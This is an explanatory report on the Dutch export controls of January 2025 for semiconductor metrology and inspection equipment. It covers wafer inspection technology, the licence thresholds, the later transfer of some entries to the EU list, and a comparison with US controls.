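# The January 2025 Dutch export controls on chip measurement and inspection equipment

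## What measurement and inspection machines do, and what the Netherlands already controlled

On 15 January 2025 the Dutch government announced that, from 1 April 2025, companies would need a licence to send certain machines for measuring and inspecting unfinished chips outside the European Union. The rules are in a ministerial order, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette. The order also covers some machines that deposit or clean thin layers of material, and one kind of software for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. It amended the Regulation on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment ("the Dutch regulation"), which took effect on 1 September 2023 and at first covered lithography and a handful of deposition tools.

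### A wafer's way through the factory

A chip starts as one of many copies of the same circuit on a wafer, a silicon disc that is usually 300 mm across in modern factories. The factory builds the circuits in layers, and most layers go through similar steps. A deposition machine covers the wafer with a thin film, such as a metal or an insulator. For lithography, another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive material, and a scanner projects the pattern of a mask onto it. A developer then dissolves part of the resist, leaving the pattern. Etching removes the film wherever the resist no longer protects it. Cleaning removes the leftover resist and debris, and the wafer, now a patterned wafer, goes back for its next film.

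A typical chip might need 50 or more masks, according to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, though only some of the layers they pattern are critical. *Metrology and Inspection*, an introduction by the equipment maker Hitachi High-Tech, describes a manufacturing process of 400 to 600 steps that takes one to two months. If a fault in the first week goes undetected, a factory can waste weeks of further work on a chip that won't function, so factories check wafers at critical points along the way.

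Some of these checks are metrology, the measuring of features that belong on the wafer, such as the width of a line or the thickness of a film. The measurement that matters most for the Dutch controls is overlay, which is how accurately one circuit layer sits on the layer below. A contact hole that misses its wire makes no connection, even if the hole's edges are sharp. Jan Mulkens, a fellow at the Dutch lithography company ASML, told Semiconductor Engineering that leading memory and logic customers work at 2 to 2.5 nanometres of overlay (roughly ten silicon atoms in a row) on actual products.

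The best time to measure overlay is just after the resist is developed, because the factory can still strip the resist and print the layer again. After etching, the mistake is permanent, but the measurement still helps engineers correct later wafers. ASML's YieldStar optical metrology machines calculate overlay from how light diffracts off the wafer. According to ASML's *Measuring accuracy*, they usually stand in the production line and send their results back to the scanner for immediate correction.

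Measuring every wafer that comes out of a scanner is not feasible because a good correction needs readings from so many marks, according to MathWorks' *ASML Develops Virtual Metrology Technology for Semiconductor Manufacturing with Machine Learning*. ASML therefore developed software that predicts the overlay of every wafer from readings the scanner takes before exposure.

### Finding defects with light and with electrons

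Inspection is the search for defects on the wafer. Applied Materials' *Advanced Logic and Memory Need New Tools for Optical Wafer Inspection* (2024) gives two examples of minor defects that cause damage in later steps. A particle less than 20 nm wide can block the etch beneath it and leave a flaw in the pattern. Polishing can leave tiny scratches in an insulating layer, and when the factory later fills the vertical connections with metal, the metal also fills the scratches and connects wires that should stay apart. Applied Materials sells inspection machines and was about to launch a new one, so it had a commercial interest in arguing for checks at more steps, but the mechanism is not in dispute.

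Optical inspection machines shine light on the wafer and detect places where the returning light differs from what a defect-free pattern would return. In brightfield mode, they mainly collect light that the wafer reflects like a mirror. In darkfield mode, they mainly collect scattered light, so edges and bumps stand out against a dark background. Applied Materials describes brightfield as sensitive but slower. Darkfield is very fast but is typically used for defects of 20 nm or more.

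Shorter wavelengths improve resolution. Semiconductor Engineering's *E-beam vs. Optical Inspection*, a 2016 trade article, reported that the American company KLA-Tencor had moved from 257 nm light to 193 nm in its newest machine and had detected a protrusion only 5 nm in size. A defect that small is far too small for 193 nm light to form an image of, but the machine can still detect it because even a tiny bump changes the light that comes back.

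An electron beam gives a much finer view. ASML says its own electron-beam inspection has a resolution of 1 nm. The machine moves the wafer into place, aims electrons at a very small spot and builds up an image pixel by pixel. This method can also reveal breaks in buried wiring, because a disconnected wire charges differently under the beam and looks brighter or darker in the image.

Electron-beam inspection is slow. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 7 × 10¹⁶ square nanometres, so a scan with pixels 10 nm on a side would need roughly 700 trillion pixels. At an assumed 100 million pixels a second, that would take about 82 days for one wafer. Halving the pixel size would multiply the time by four. A stronger beam helps only up to a point, because electrons repel one another and the spot spreads. In 2016 Semiconductor Engineering reported that electron-beam inspection was 1,000 or more times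 slower than optical inspection, which could cover a whole wafer in about an hour. Older, undated slides from Intel give a typical pace of one chip a week. Machines have improved since, and one way to make them faster is to run several beams side by side. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* lists multibeam inspection among ASML's main research efforts of 2025.

Chipmakers therefore use both. Electron beams find the smallest defects while engineers are still developing a process, and later check known weak spots on a small part of the wafer, usually after etching. Optical machines inspect whole wafers in daily production, but they also flag many harmless blemishes. Semiconductor Engineering's *E-beam's Role Grows for Finding IC Defects* points out that someone then has to review the flagged spots under an electron microscope, which offsets some of the time saved by using light. The review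 article *Optical wafer defect inspection at the 10 nm technology node and beyond* finds that locating and classifying defects is getting harder as features shrink.

### What a defect costs

Chipmakers judge all this work by yield, the share of chips on a wafer that function. The simplest model of yield assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random, independently of one another, and that any single defect kills the chip it lands on. If a chip has area A and the wafer has D defects per unit of area, the average chip catches A × D defects. The probability that a chip catches none, and works, is then

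Y = exp(−A × D)

The formula punishes large chips severely.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |

If a wafer holds 80 of the large chips, the factory gets about 36 good ones in the first case, 16 in the second and one or two in the third. Processing the wafer costs the same in all three cases.

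These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real factory. Real defects cluster, some are harmless, and others recur at the same place on every chip because of a fault in the mask or the design. But the model helps explain why engineers want to inspect intermediate steps. D is the sum of the defects per cm² that each step adds, so over 500 steps, an average of 0.0002 per step gives a D of 0.1, and 0.001 per step gives 0.5. Engineers cannot tell from a dead chip at the end of the line which step caused the defect.

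Engineers use an inspection machine to see where defects appear and what they look like. From that they may trace the cause to, say, a dirty chamber or a badly tuned etch, which they then have to fix themselves. A factory without good inspection machines can still make chips, but its engineers will probably need longer to bring D down, and it will throw away more wafers in the meantime.

### The Dutch regulation before 2025

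The European Union sets most of the rules for its member states' export controls on dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Exporters in every member state need a licence to send items out of the EU if they are on the common list in Annex I of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021). Article 9 allows a member state to ban the export of dual-use items that are not on the list, or require a licence for them, for reasons of public security or human rights. The member state must notify the European Commission and the other member states and give its precise reasons, and the Commission publishes the measure. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) lists measures under Article 9 in 19 of the 27 member states, including the Netherlands.

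A national list binds exporters in the country that adopts it, and Article 10 extends it to exporters in other EU countries in limited cases. For example, a German company exporting a machine that appears only on the Dutch list needs a licence under Article 10 only if the German authorities have told it that the machine may be meant for a use that threatens public security or human rights.

The Dutch government announced its use of Article 9 in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023 and published the full regulation in the Staatscourant on 30 June as the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). Its main provision forbids the export of the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister for foreign trade. This covers only exports that leave the EU's customs territory, so a sale to a factory in Germany needs no licence. Exporters apply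 to customs and must name the destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs may also ask for the sales contract and a statement of what the buyer will do with the machine. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can later withdraw it on grounds of foreign or security policy.

In its explanatory note, the government justifies the controls by arguing that advanced chips can contribute to advanced weapons, so the state needs to know the end user and end use beforehand. It also mentions other "significant implications" for the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies, without saying what they are. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the step country-neutral. The government expected 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that, from a very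 small number of companies.

The 2023 list covered

- lithography scanners above a certain performance;
- pellicles for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the thin membranes that keep dust off a mask, and the equipment to make them;
- three kinds of machine that deposit or grow thin films;
- the software and technology that go with these items.

It had no entry for metrology or inspection.

For scanners that use light of 193 nm or longer, the regulation sets two tests, and a machine needs a licence only if it meets both. One concerns resolution, the smallest feature a scanner can print, which the regulation calculates as

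minimum resolvable feature size = wavelength × 0.25 / maximum numerical aperture

A scanner meets the resolution test if its calculated resolution is 45 nm or less. The machines at issue are DUV immersion scanners, which print with 193 nm deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. The water allows a numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, of up to 1.35. This gives a resolution as low as 193 × 0.25 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. Dry scanners using the same light do not meet the test, because a lens that works in air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, which limits the resolution to about 48 nm at best.

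It cannot separate a new immersion scanner from an older one with the same lens aperture, so the regulation uses a figure called dedicated chuck overlay, which measures how accurately a scanner places a new pattern on one that the same scanner printed before. (The chuck is the table that holds the wafer.) A lower number is better, and the 2023 text required a licence at 1.50 nm or less. Overlay on real products, like the 2 to 2.5 nm that Mulkens mentioned, tends to be worse than this machine figure because processing also warps the wafer slightly and other machines add errors.

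Controlling overlay also makes technical sense because chipmakers need good overlay to make lines finer than one exposure allows. They split a layer over two or more exposures and fit the second set of lines between the first, so any overlay error becomes an error in line spacing. With good overlay, an immersion scanner can use this method to produce patterns well below its nominal 36 nm.

The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), the first amendment, appeared a year later, on 6 September 2024, and took effect the next day. It added a second overlay band but did not change the resolution test.

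| Dedicated chuck overlay | Dutch licence required since | ASML immersion scanners |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | 1 September 2023 | NXT:2000i and later |
| above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | 7 September 2024 | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| above 2.40 nm | no entry | older models |

The minister, Reinette Klever, gave security as the reason and pointed to "the current geopolitical context" in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024). The announcement stresses that officials assess applications case by case and that the measure is not an export ban. The Dutch trade outlet Computable said more bluntly that in practice the change was mainly about exports to China and followed American policy.

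In practice, the amendment meant that ASML would apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to ship the 1970i and 1980i. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) describes this as a technical change with no expected effect on the company's financial outlook. The Dutch forecast was only nine extra applications at the start and five a year thereafter. The amendment also lowered a temperature threshold in one of the deposition entries from 45 °C to 30 °C, which brings in slightly more machines, but it still did not cover metrology and inspection equipment.

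Part of this national list has since moved to the EU's common control list, Annex I. The Commission published a new version of Annex I on 14 November 2025, and it took effect the following day. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the update included items that EU member states supported but on which the international export control regimes had not reached unanimity. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) records that scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less moved to the common list. The band from 1.50 to 2.40 nm stayed in the Dutch regulation, as did the metrology and inspection machines that the January 2025 order had added.

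## What the January 2025 order put under licence

The January 2025 order replaced the Dutch regulation's entire annex, which lists the items that need a licence. The September 2024 version in the Staatscourant had six entries for equipment, and the new one has eighteen. Only two of the twelve additions concern measurement and inspection, although the government used these as its example when it announced the change. *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the new annex as more precise and technically up to date.

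The codes in the annex follow the pattern of the EU list, in which 3 stands for electronics, B for equipment, D for software and E for technology (know-how such as designs and manuals). The two entries for measurement and inspection are 3B802.c.1 and 3B802.c.2.

### Machines that find defects

Entry 3B802.c.1 covers systems for finding or inspecting defects on patterned wafers of 300 mm or more. Such a system needs a licence if its maker designed or adapted it to find defects of 21 nm or smaller and it uses at least one of these technologies:

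- a light source with a wavelength below 400 nm;
- an electron beam with a resolution of 1.65 nm or better;
- a cold field emission source, in which a strong electric field pulls electrons out of an unheated tip (they leave with nearly equal energies, so they are easier to focus);
- two or more electron-beam sources.

The entry's 21 nm limit means it also covers machines that are no longer good enough for the newest chips. Van Gerven (2025), in *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list*, compared the limit with ASML's statement to investors that leading-edge factories now deal with defects below 10 nm. The limit is close to the range of fast darkfield inspection, which Applied Materials described as typically suited to defects of 20 nm or more.

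The wavelength condition probably excludes very few optical machines. The 193 nm and 257 nm machines of a decade ago meet it, and makers have good reason to use ultraviolet light to find 21 nm defects. The electron-beam conditions are more selective. ASML's figure of 1 nm for its electron-beam inspection is well inside the limit, but the conditions exclude a coarser machine with a single heated source.

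The wording could cause disputes on two points. The last condition counts electron sources, but some multibeam machines split the electrons from one source into many beams. Such a machine would arguably not meet this condition, though it would still need a licence if its resolution were 1.65 nm or better. The annex also sets no minimum share of 21 nm defects that a machine must catch to count as "finding" them. Inspection machines catch most large particles, fewer small ones and hardly any very small ones, with no sharp cut-off, so borderline cases will depend a lot on the maker's own specifications.

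### Machines that measure overlay

Entry 3B802.c.2 covers systems for measuring overlay or focus on production wafers, either after the factory develops the resist or after it etches the film. It applies only to systems that work from images or diffraction and measure overlay with an accuracy of 0.5 nm or better. The system must also either be designed for integration into a track, the machine that applies and develops resist, or be able to switch to another wavelength and take a measurement within 25 milliseconds.

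Both features make it practical to measure more wafers. A system inside the track can measure a wafer as it leaves the developer, early enough to reprint it. Fast switching helps because a slightly lopsided overlay mark can give a misleading reading at one wavelength, and a second wavelength helps to expose the error. Measuring 500 marks at two wavelengths each requires 1,000 readings, which take 25 seconds at 25 ms each and more than four minutes at 250 ms each, not counting the time to move the wafer.

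ASML's YieldStar machines use diffraction, so whether a given model needs a licence depends on its accuracy and on these two features. The annex does not define accuracy, although it gives a formula for the resolution of scanners and defines their overlay. The entry mentions systems that measure overlay or focus, but its accuracy test concerns overlay alone, so a machine that measured only focus would seem to fall outside the entry.

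The order leaves out much of what engineers call metrology. Neither entry covers machines that only measure line width or film thickness, or machines that search bare wafers for defects. The defect-inspection entry also doesn't cover machines built only for 200 mm wafers, although the overlay entry sets no wafer size. Van Gerven noted that the Dutch company Nearfield Instruments also appears to be unaffected. Its machines use atomic force technology, which traces the surface of a wafer with a very fine tip, and neither entry mentions that method.

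### Three invented machines

The machines in this table do not exist, but their figures are plausible.

| Machine | Specifications | Dutch licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A: optical inspection | 300 mm patterned wafers; 266 nm light; designed to find 18 nm defects | Yes, under 3B802.c.1 |
| B: electron-beam inspection | 300 mm patterned wafers; designed to find 10 nm defects; one heated source; 1.8 nm resolution | No |
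| C: overlay measurement | Stand-alone; measures by diffraction after development; accurate to 0.4 nm; switches wavelength and measures in 20 ms | Yes, under 3B802.c.2 |

Machine B finds smaller defects than machine A but needs no licence, because it uses none of the four technologies. Its resolution is 0.15 nm coarser than the limit. It would need a licence if its maker improved the resolution to 1.6 nm or fitted a cold source. B is not a direct substitute for A, though, because an electron beam is far too slow to inspect whole wafers in daily production.

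A maker might have to give up little to avoid the licence requirement. If Machine C took 30 ms to switch instead of 20 ms, it would not need a licence, as long as it was not designed for a track. A factory using it would lose some speed but no accuracy. However, customs might not accept a machine slowed only by a software setting, because the hardware could still switch faster.

Even machine B can need a licence. Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, the authorities can require one for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that it may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Sixteen member states (Belgium only in part) also require a licence when exporters themselves have grounds to suspect such a use, but the Netherlands does not, according to the European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026).

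### The other additions

The remaining ten equipment entries concern steps that come before or after inspection.

| Equipment | New entries | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 2 | Removing polymer residue and copper oxide in preparation for copper deposition in a vacuum; dry removal of oxides or contamination in several chambers or stations |
| Metal deposition | 2 | Depositing molybdenum or ruthenium one atomic layer at a time; growing tungsten or molybdenum selectively without a barrier layer |
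| Insulator deposition | 5 | Coating or filling very narrow gaps with materials that have specified electrical properties |
| Scanner upgrades | 1 | Raising the output of a controlled immersion scanner by 1% or more |

The thresholds for deposition are as detailed as those for inspection. A machine that deposits molybdenum or ruthenium needs a licence if its metal source can run above 75 °C and its chamber can use a hydrogen-containing gas at a pressure of at least 4 kPa. The insulator entries set limits on the dielectric constant, which measures how strongly a material responds to an electric field. Chipmakers want a low value between neighbouring wires so that the wires interfere less with each other. Two other entries cover insulators with a high value, above 35 or 40, for openings at least 50 or 200 times as deep as they are wide. One would expect these proportions in memory chips, which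 store charge in tall, thin capacitors.

The entry on scanner upgrades has a low threshold of 1%, which is two and a half wafers an hour on a scanner that prints 250. It also applies to upgrades for scanners that a factory outside the EU already owns, so an upgrade can need a licence even if the original machine was exported under one.

The order also changed an older entry, for machines that grow crystalline silicon or silicon-germanium on the wafer. In September 2024 such a machine needed a licence only if, among other things, it had several chambers and kept the wafer in a high vacuum or an inert atmosphere between steps. The order dropped that condition. The Government of the Netherlands mentioned "certain textual changes" in its announcement, some of them technical and legal, but this one brings more machines under the licence requirement, because the entry covers only machines that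 meet all its conditions.

### Software, technology and parts

The order's software and technology entries do not cover metrology and inspection equipment. Each entry lists the equipment it applies to by code, and none lists 3B802. Lester (2026), in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, summarises the Dutch list as equipment for lithography, deposition, etching and metrology, "along with related software and technology", which is too broad for metrology and inspection.

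The codes are easy to confuse. Entries 3D808 and 3E808 cover software and technology for the two kinds of cleaning machine, 3B801.c.1 and 3B801.c.2. The inspection and overlay entries have the same endings but begin with 3B802.

One new software entry, 3D809, covers computational lithography software designed or adapted for developing or producing patterns on DUV masks. The software needs a licence whether or not anyone ships a machine with it. A scanner blurs and distorts the pattern on its mask, so a mask that simply copied the intended circuit would print badly. The software models the distortion and changes the shapes on the mask to compensate, for example by adding small extensions at the corners. Chipmakers do this work before the mask is made, and it doesn't involve inspecting finished wafers.

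A Dutch company needs a licence to export an inspection machine that meets the thresholds, but if it later sends the customer a separate program that classifies defects better, no entry in the annex covers the program. The annex doesn't cover design drawings or repair manuals either. Better software could improve a machine the customer already has, while drawings alone would mainly help a company trying to build its own.

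The rules on spare parts are less clear. The heading of 3B801 extends its controls to "specially designed parts and accessories", but the heading of 3B802 has no such phrase. Article 1 of the parent regulation, published in the Staatscourant in June 2023, defines the controlled equipment as including specially designed parts "as referred to in the annex". An exporter could read this as covering only parts the annex mentions, while customs could read it as covering parts for anything in the annex. The exporter's reading seems stronger, because the phrase in the heading of 3B801 would be redundant if the regulation already covered parts for everything in the annex.

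The order has no entry for servicing. It forbids unlicensed exports from the Netherlands, and an engineer who travels abroad to recalibrate an inspection machine does not export one. If the repair needs a new electron source, there is still the question of whether the order covers parts. Brokering is also largely outside the order. When a Dutch firm arranges a sale between two countries outside the EU, no goods leave the Netherlands. According to the European Commission, Dutch law requires a licence for brokering items that are not on the EU list only in cases such as those involving weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

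### What exporters have to do

Since 1 April 2025, companies have needed a licence to send a listed machine from the Netherlands to any destination outside the EU, including close allies such as the United States and Japan. The Dutch government stated that the measure "does not constitute an export ban". It decides case by case, so it can approve a sale to one factory and refuse the same machine to another.

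Exporters apply on a form from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration. They can use the same form for a *sondage*, a trial application that helps a company find out whether it is likely to get a licence before it commits to a delivery. This is useful for machines that take a long time to build.

Existing licences remained valid until their expiry dates. This helped exporters of lithography and deposition equipment more than sellers of inspection machines, who had not previously needed a Dutch licence. The order made no exception for contracts signed before April. It gave companies 76 days' notice, compared with one day in September 2024, and during that time the Dutch regulation did not yet require a licence to export the newly listed machines.

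The government did not forecast the number of licence applications this time. It expected a smaller administrative burden than from earlier changes to the regulation, and wrote that very few companies export the equipment. ASML told the trade publication Bits&Chips that it expected "no additional impact".

Reinette Klever, the minister for foreign trade, justified the controls by citing "increased security risks associated with the uncontrolled export" of this equipment. The Government of the Netherlands explained that buyers could combine it with technology from other countries to make advanced chips, which could play a key role in advanced military applications. That is a sensible reason to control equipment that cannot make a chip by itself. But neither Klever nor the explanatory note explained what had changed since September to increase the risk.

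The note accompanying the order also refers to "undesirable (military) end use". The brackets around "military" leave room for objections to non-military uses, although the note gives no examples. Neither the order nor the announcement mentions China or artificial intelligence. Van Gerven presented the change as following an update of the American rules six weeks earlier.

### From the Dutch list to the European one

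Delegated Regulation 2025/2003 shortened the Dutch list again in November 2025 by adding some of its items to Annex I, the EU's common control list. The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour since its attack on Ukraine for the difficulty of reaching agreement in the international export control regimes. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, and it added the items on that basis. The European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) applies directly in every member state, so an exporter in Germany or France now needs a licence for these items too.

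The Dutch government removed the duplicates from its own list with an order in the Staatscourant of 24 November, which applied retroactively from 15 November. Five equipment entries moved to the EU list:

- immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less;
- EUV pellicles;
- machines for growing crystalline silicon or silicon-germanium;
- machines for depositing certain metals that set a transistor's threshold voltage;
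- machines for filling narrow gaps with an insulator.

All five come from the original Dutch list of 2023. Everything the Netherlands added in September 2024 and January 2025 stayed under national control, including both 3B802.c entries and the software entry 3D809. The thresholds for inspection and overlay machines did not change. Customs converted the affected licences itself, so exporters did not have to reapply.

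The government did not explain why the newer entries were not moved with the others. Timing may be part of the reason, since the member states announced their agreement less than eight weeks after the January 2025 order took effect. Some governments may also have been unwilling to control these machines, but there is no public evidence either way.

The EU updated Annex I again on 20 November 2026, through Delegated Regulation 2026/2288. AEB's *Check your material master*, a guide from a trade software maker, lists additions that include equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for EUV masks and for cleaning single wafers. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) also lists equipment for inspecting EUV masks. This equipment examines the master pattern, not the wafers printed from it, so its addition does not replace the Dutch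 entry for wafer inspection. Neither summary mentions patterned-wafer inspection or overlay measurement, so both 3B802.c entries appear to remain national controls.

The November 2025 order seems to be the latest Dutch amendment. Another may follow soon, because the new EU entries on molybdenum and ruthenium probably overlap with the Dutch ones. Last time, the government published its correction nine days after the EU change.

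As long as the inspection and overlay entries remain national, Article 10 of the EU regulation determines how they apply in the rest of the EU. Under it, other member states can require a licence for an item on the published Dutch list without adopting their own list, but only after warning the exporter about that item.

The Commission's compilation of national lists, published in July 2026, covers the Netherlands, Spain and Finland. According to Lester, Spain's list also covers semiconductor manufacturing and inspection equipment, so the Netherlands is not the only member state with national controls in this field.

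## How closely the Dutch controls match those of the United States

On 2 December 2024, six weeks before the Dutch announcement, the United States issued its own controls on measurement and inspection machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, set them out in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The two governments now list nearly the same machines, but they require licences for different sets of buyers and decide on applications separately. "Alignment" can refer to the lists, the licence requirements or the decisions, and two countries with identical lists can still approve very different sales.

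### The machines on the two lists

The American controls on this equipment are in two new entries of the US control list, 3B993 and 3B994, with related software in 3D993.

| Item | Dutch entry | US entry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that find defects on patterned wafers | 3B802.c.1 | 3B993.q.1 |
| Machines that measure overlay or focus after developing or etching | 3B802.c.2 | 3B993.q.2.b |
| Computational lithography software for DUV masks | 3D809 | 3D993.c |
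| Stand-alone machines that measure wafer shape before exposure | none | 3B993.q.2.a |
| Optical machines that measure film thickness or critical dimensions such as line width | none | 3B994.q.3 |
| Software for developing or producing inspection and overlay machines | none | 3D993.a |

For the two kinds of machine on both lists, the US and Dutch figures are identical, including the 21 nm defect size and the 0.5 nm overlay accuracy. The remaining differences are tiny. The US entry defines fast wavelength switching in an overlay machine as switching and measuring in less than 25 milliseconds, and the Dutch entry as doing so within 25 milliseconds, so a machine that took exactly 25 milliseconds would meet only the Dutch condition.

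Dutch officials seem to have worked from the legal text of the American entries, or from a shared draft. In its commentary on the overlay entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security writes as if a machine must both fit into a track and have fast wavelength switching. The American legal text and the Dutch entry require only one of the two.

The rest of the Dutch annex also resembles the US controls. The Netherlands dropped the requirement for a high vacuum or inert atmosphere from its entry on growing crystalline silicon, as the US had done in its December 2024 rule. The bureau said it wanted to cover all machines with similar performance, whatever their design, and did not intend to widen the control. It also converted the temperature limit from Celsius to kelvin. The Dutch entry in the Staatscourant gives 958 K, with 685 °C in brackets.

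More importantly, the Dutch order omits two kinds of machine that the United States controls. The first kind measures a wafer's shape before exposure so that the scanner can correct for warping. The United States controls these machines if they serve an EUV scanner or an immersion scanner with a numerical aperture above 1.3. The second kind uses optics to measure films or critical dimensions. The United States controls these if they have software for measuring non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the wafer and are typical of advanced logic chips. The Dutch order gives no reason for either omission. Officials may have seen little point in listing machines that no Dutch company exports, but this is a guess.

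The U.S. and Dutch controls on software differ less than they seem to. U.S. entry 3D993.a covers software for developing or producing the machines, so it does not appear to cover a program that only helps a customer classify defects. The Dutch list does not cover such a program either.

The Dutch and American lists began to differ on parts a day after the Dutch announcement. On 16 January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which, among many other changes, extended 3B993 and 3B994 to "specially designed" components and accessories. The heading of the Dutch entry for inspection and overlay machines has no such phrase, so an exporter has a better argument under Dutch law than under American law that spare parts are not controlled.

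### Which sales need a licence

The Dutch licence requirement covers every destination outside the EU, but the American one depends much more on the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security placed inspection and overlay machines under lighter controls than the most advanced equipment because these machines also have "legitimate applications in non-advanced-node production". It therefore decided not to require a licence for the whole of China.

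Apart from general anti-terrorism controls, the requirement attached to 3B993 applies to Footnote 5 entities. These are companies marked with a reference to footnote 5 on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations it considers a security or foreign policy risk. The bureau says it added 16 entities with this designation in December 2024 because they supported, or could support, China's production of advanced chips.

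American exporters also need a licence under an older control if they know that a machine is going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced-node chips, even if the factory is not on the Entity List. The legal definition of an advanced node covers

- logic chips at the 16/14 nm generation or below, or with non-planar transistors;
- NAND flash memory with at least 128 layers;
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, if its memory cells are small enough or packed densely enough.

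An unlisted Chinese factory that makes only older chips can normally buy an American inspection machine without an American licence, but buying the same kind of machine from the Netherlands requires a Dutch licence. On paper, the Dutch control is therefore wider for these machines, even though American officials are usually described as the stricter side.

### How American law reaches machines made abroad

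American export law ordinarily applies to goods in the United States and to American goods abroad. A foreign direct product rule extends it to goods that foreign companies make outside the United States using American technology, software or tools. The December 2024 US rule created one for Footnote 5 entities.

This rule covers an inspection machine of a listed type only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that a Footnote 5 entity is involved in the deal, and the machine has a link to American technology. A single chip from a factory that uses certain American tools is enough of a link. The bureau presumes that every chip comes from such a factory, because the tools are so common. Since an inspection machine is full of electronics, its maker will find it very hard to show that there is no American link.

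The rule covers equipment but not software, so it does not apply to computational lithography software written in the Netherlands. However, that software needs a Dutch licence to leave the EU.

A machine can be subject to American law and still not need an American licence. Supplement no. 4 to part 742 of the US regulations lists 33 countries that are excluded from some of the licence requirements. The list includes the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, but not Taiwan or South Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that the governments on the list belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the authority to control the important equipment themselves.

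The exclusion took effect before the Dutch order and did not depend on it. American exporters and many foreign ones had to comply with the new equipment controls from 31 December 2024, but the Dutch licence requirement began only on 1 April 2025. In the three months between, a Dutch company could normally send a Dutch-made inspection machine to a Footnote 5 factory without a licence from either government.

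### The same machine from three places

Machine A from the earlier table is an invented optical machine that finds 18 nm defects. Suppose companies without a Chinese parent make it in the Netherlands, Taiwan and California and sell it to China after 1 April 2025. The table below leaves out any licence that Taiwan itself may require.

| Made in and shipped from | To a Footnote 5 factory | To an unlisted factory that makes only older chips |
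|---|---|---|
| The Netherlands | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |
| Taiwan | US licence | Neither |
| California | US licence | Neither |

The country exclusion exempts the Dutch exporter from the American licence requirement. It does not cover the exporter in Taiwan, who needs an American licence under the foreign direct product rule. The Californian exporter needs one under ordinary American export law.

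The US rule expressly requires a licence for 3B993 machines shipped from Taiwan, even by companies with headquarters in an excluded country such as the Netherlands. This matters to ASML, which entered electron-beam inspection by buying the Taiwanese company Hermes Microvision in 2016. If ASML ships such a machine directly from Taiwan to a Footnote 5 factory, it needs a US licence, and the Dutch order does not apply because the machine is not exported from the Netherlands. Which government controls the sale of each model therefore depends on where ASML ships it from.

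The country exclusion also doesn't cover every machine exported from the Netherlands. If the Californian machine went to the Footnote 5 factory through a Dutch warehouse, the exporter would need both an American and a Dutch licence, because the machine would still be American. A Dutch machine can also need both licences if controlled American parts make up a large enough share of its value.

American controls also continue after delivery. If a Footnote 5 factory buys a used Dutch inspection machine from another company in China, the seller needs an American licence for the transfer, even though the original export needed only a Dutch one. Moving a new machine from a warehouse to the factory it was always meant for does not count as a transfer. A later sale inside China needs no new Dutch licence, whatever conditions the original one carried, because it is not an export from the Netherlands.

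In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its foreign direct product rule to more buyers. For goods under that rule, it now treats any factory in China that makes advanced-node logic or DRAM chips much like a Footnote 5 entity, even if the factory is not on the Entity List. The exporter in Taiwan therefore needs an American licence to supply those factories too. The bureau did not make this change for factories that make only NAND flash memory, and it kept the exclusion for the Netherlands.

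### Who decides, and by what standard

Officials can reach opposite decisions under the same licence requirement. For Footnote 5 entities, American officials follow the review policy in each company's entry on the Entity List. If the entry sets no other policy, they review an application case by case when the same job can be done by a foreign-made machine that needs no American licence under these rules. A Dutch inspection machine could qualify, so an exporter in Taiwan might argue that a refusal would only send the customer to a Dutch competitor. The Dutch government could still refuse that competitor a licence.

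The Dutch order contains no presumption for or against approval and gives the United States no formal say in Dutch decisions. The minister could approve a sale that Washington would refuse, or the reverse.

American officials are aware of this difference. For the most advanced equipment, the Bureau of Industry and Security accepts the controls of a country outside supplement no. 4 as equivalent only if that country lists the item and "applies the same license review policy". The Netherlands is named in the supplement, so its exporters keep their exclusion whether or not Dutch officials decide license applications as American officials would.

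### Why the Netherlands adopted the list

The Dutch government says that it acted for reasons of public security and that the annex reflects the latest technical knowledge. This may well be true, but the statement is weak evidence of motive, because a minister who acted mainly to satisfy the United States would have had to give much the same explanation to meet the conditions of Article 9 of the EU regulation.

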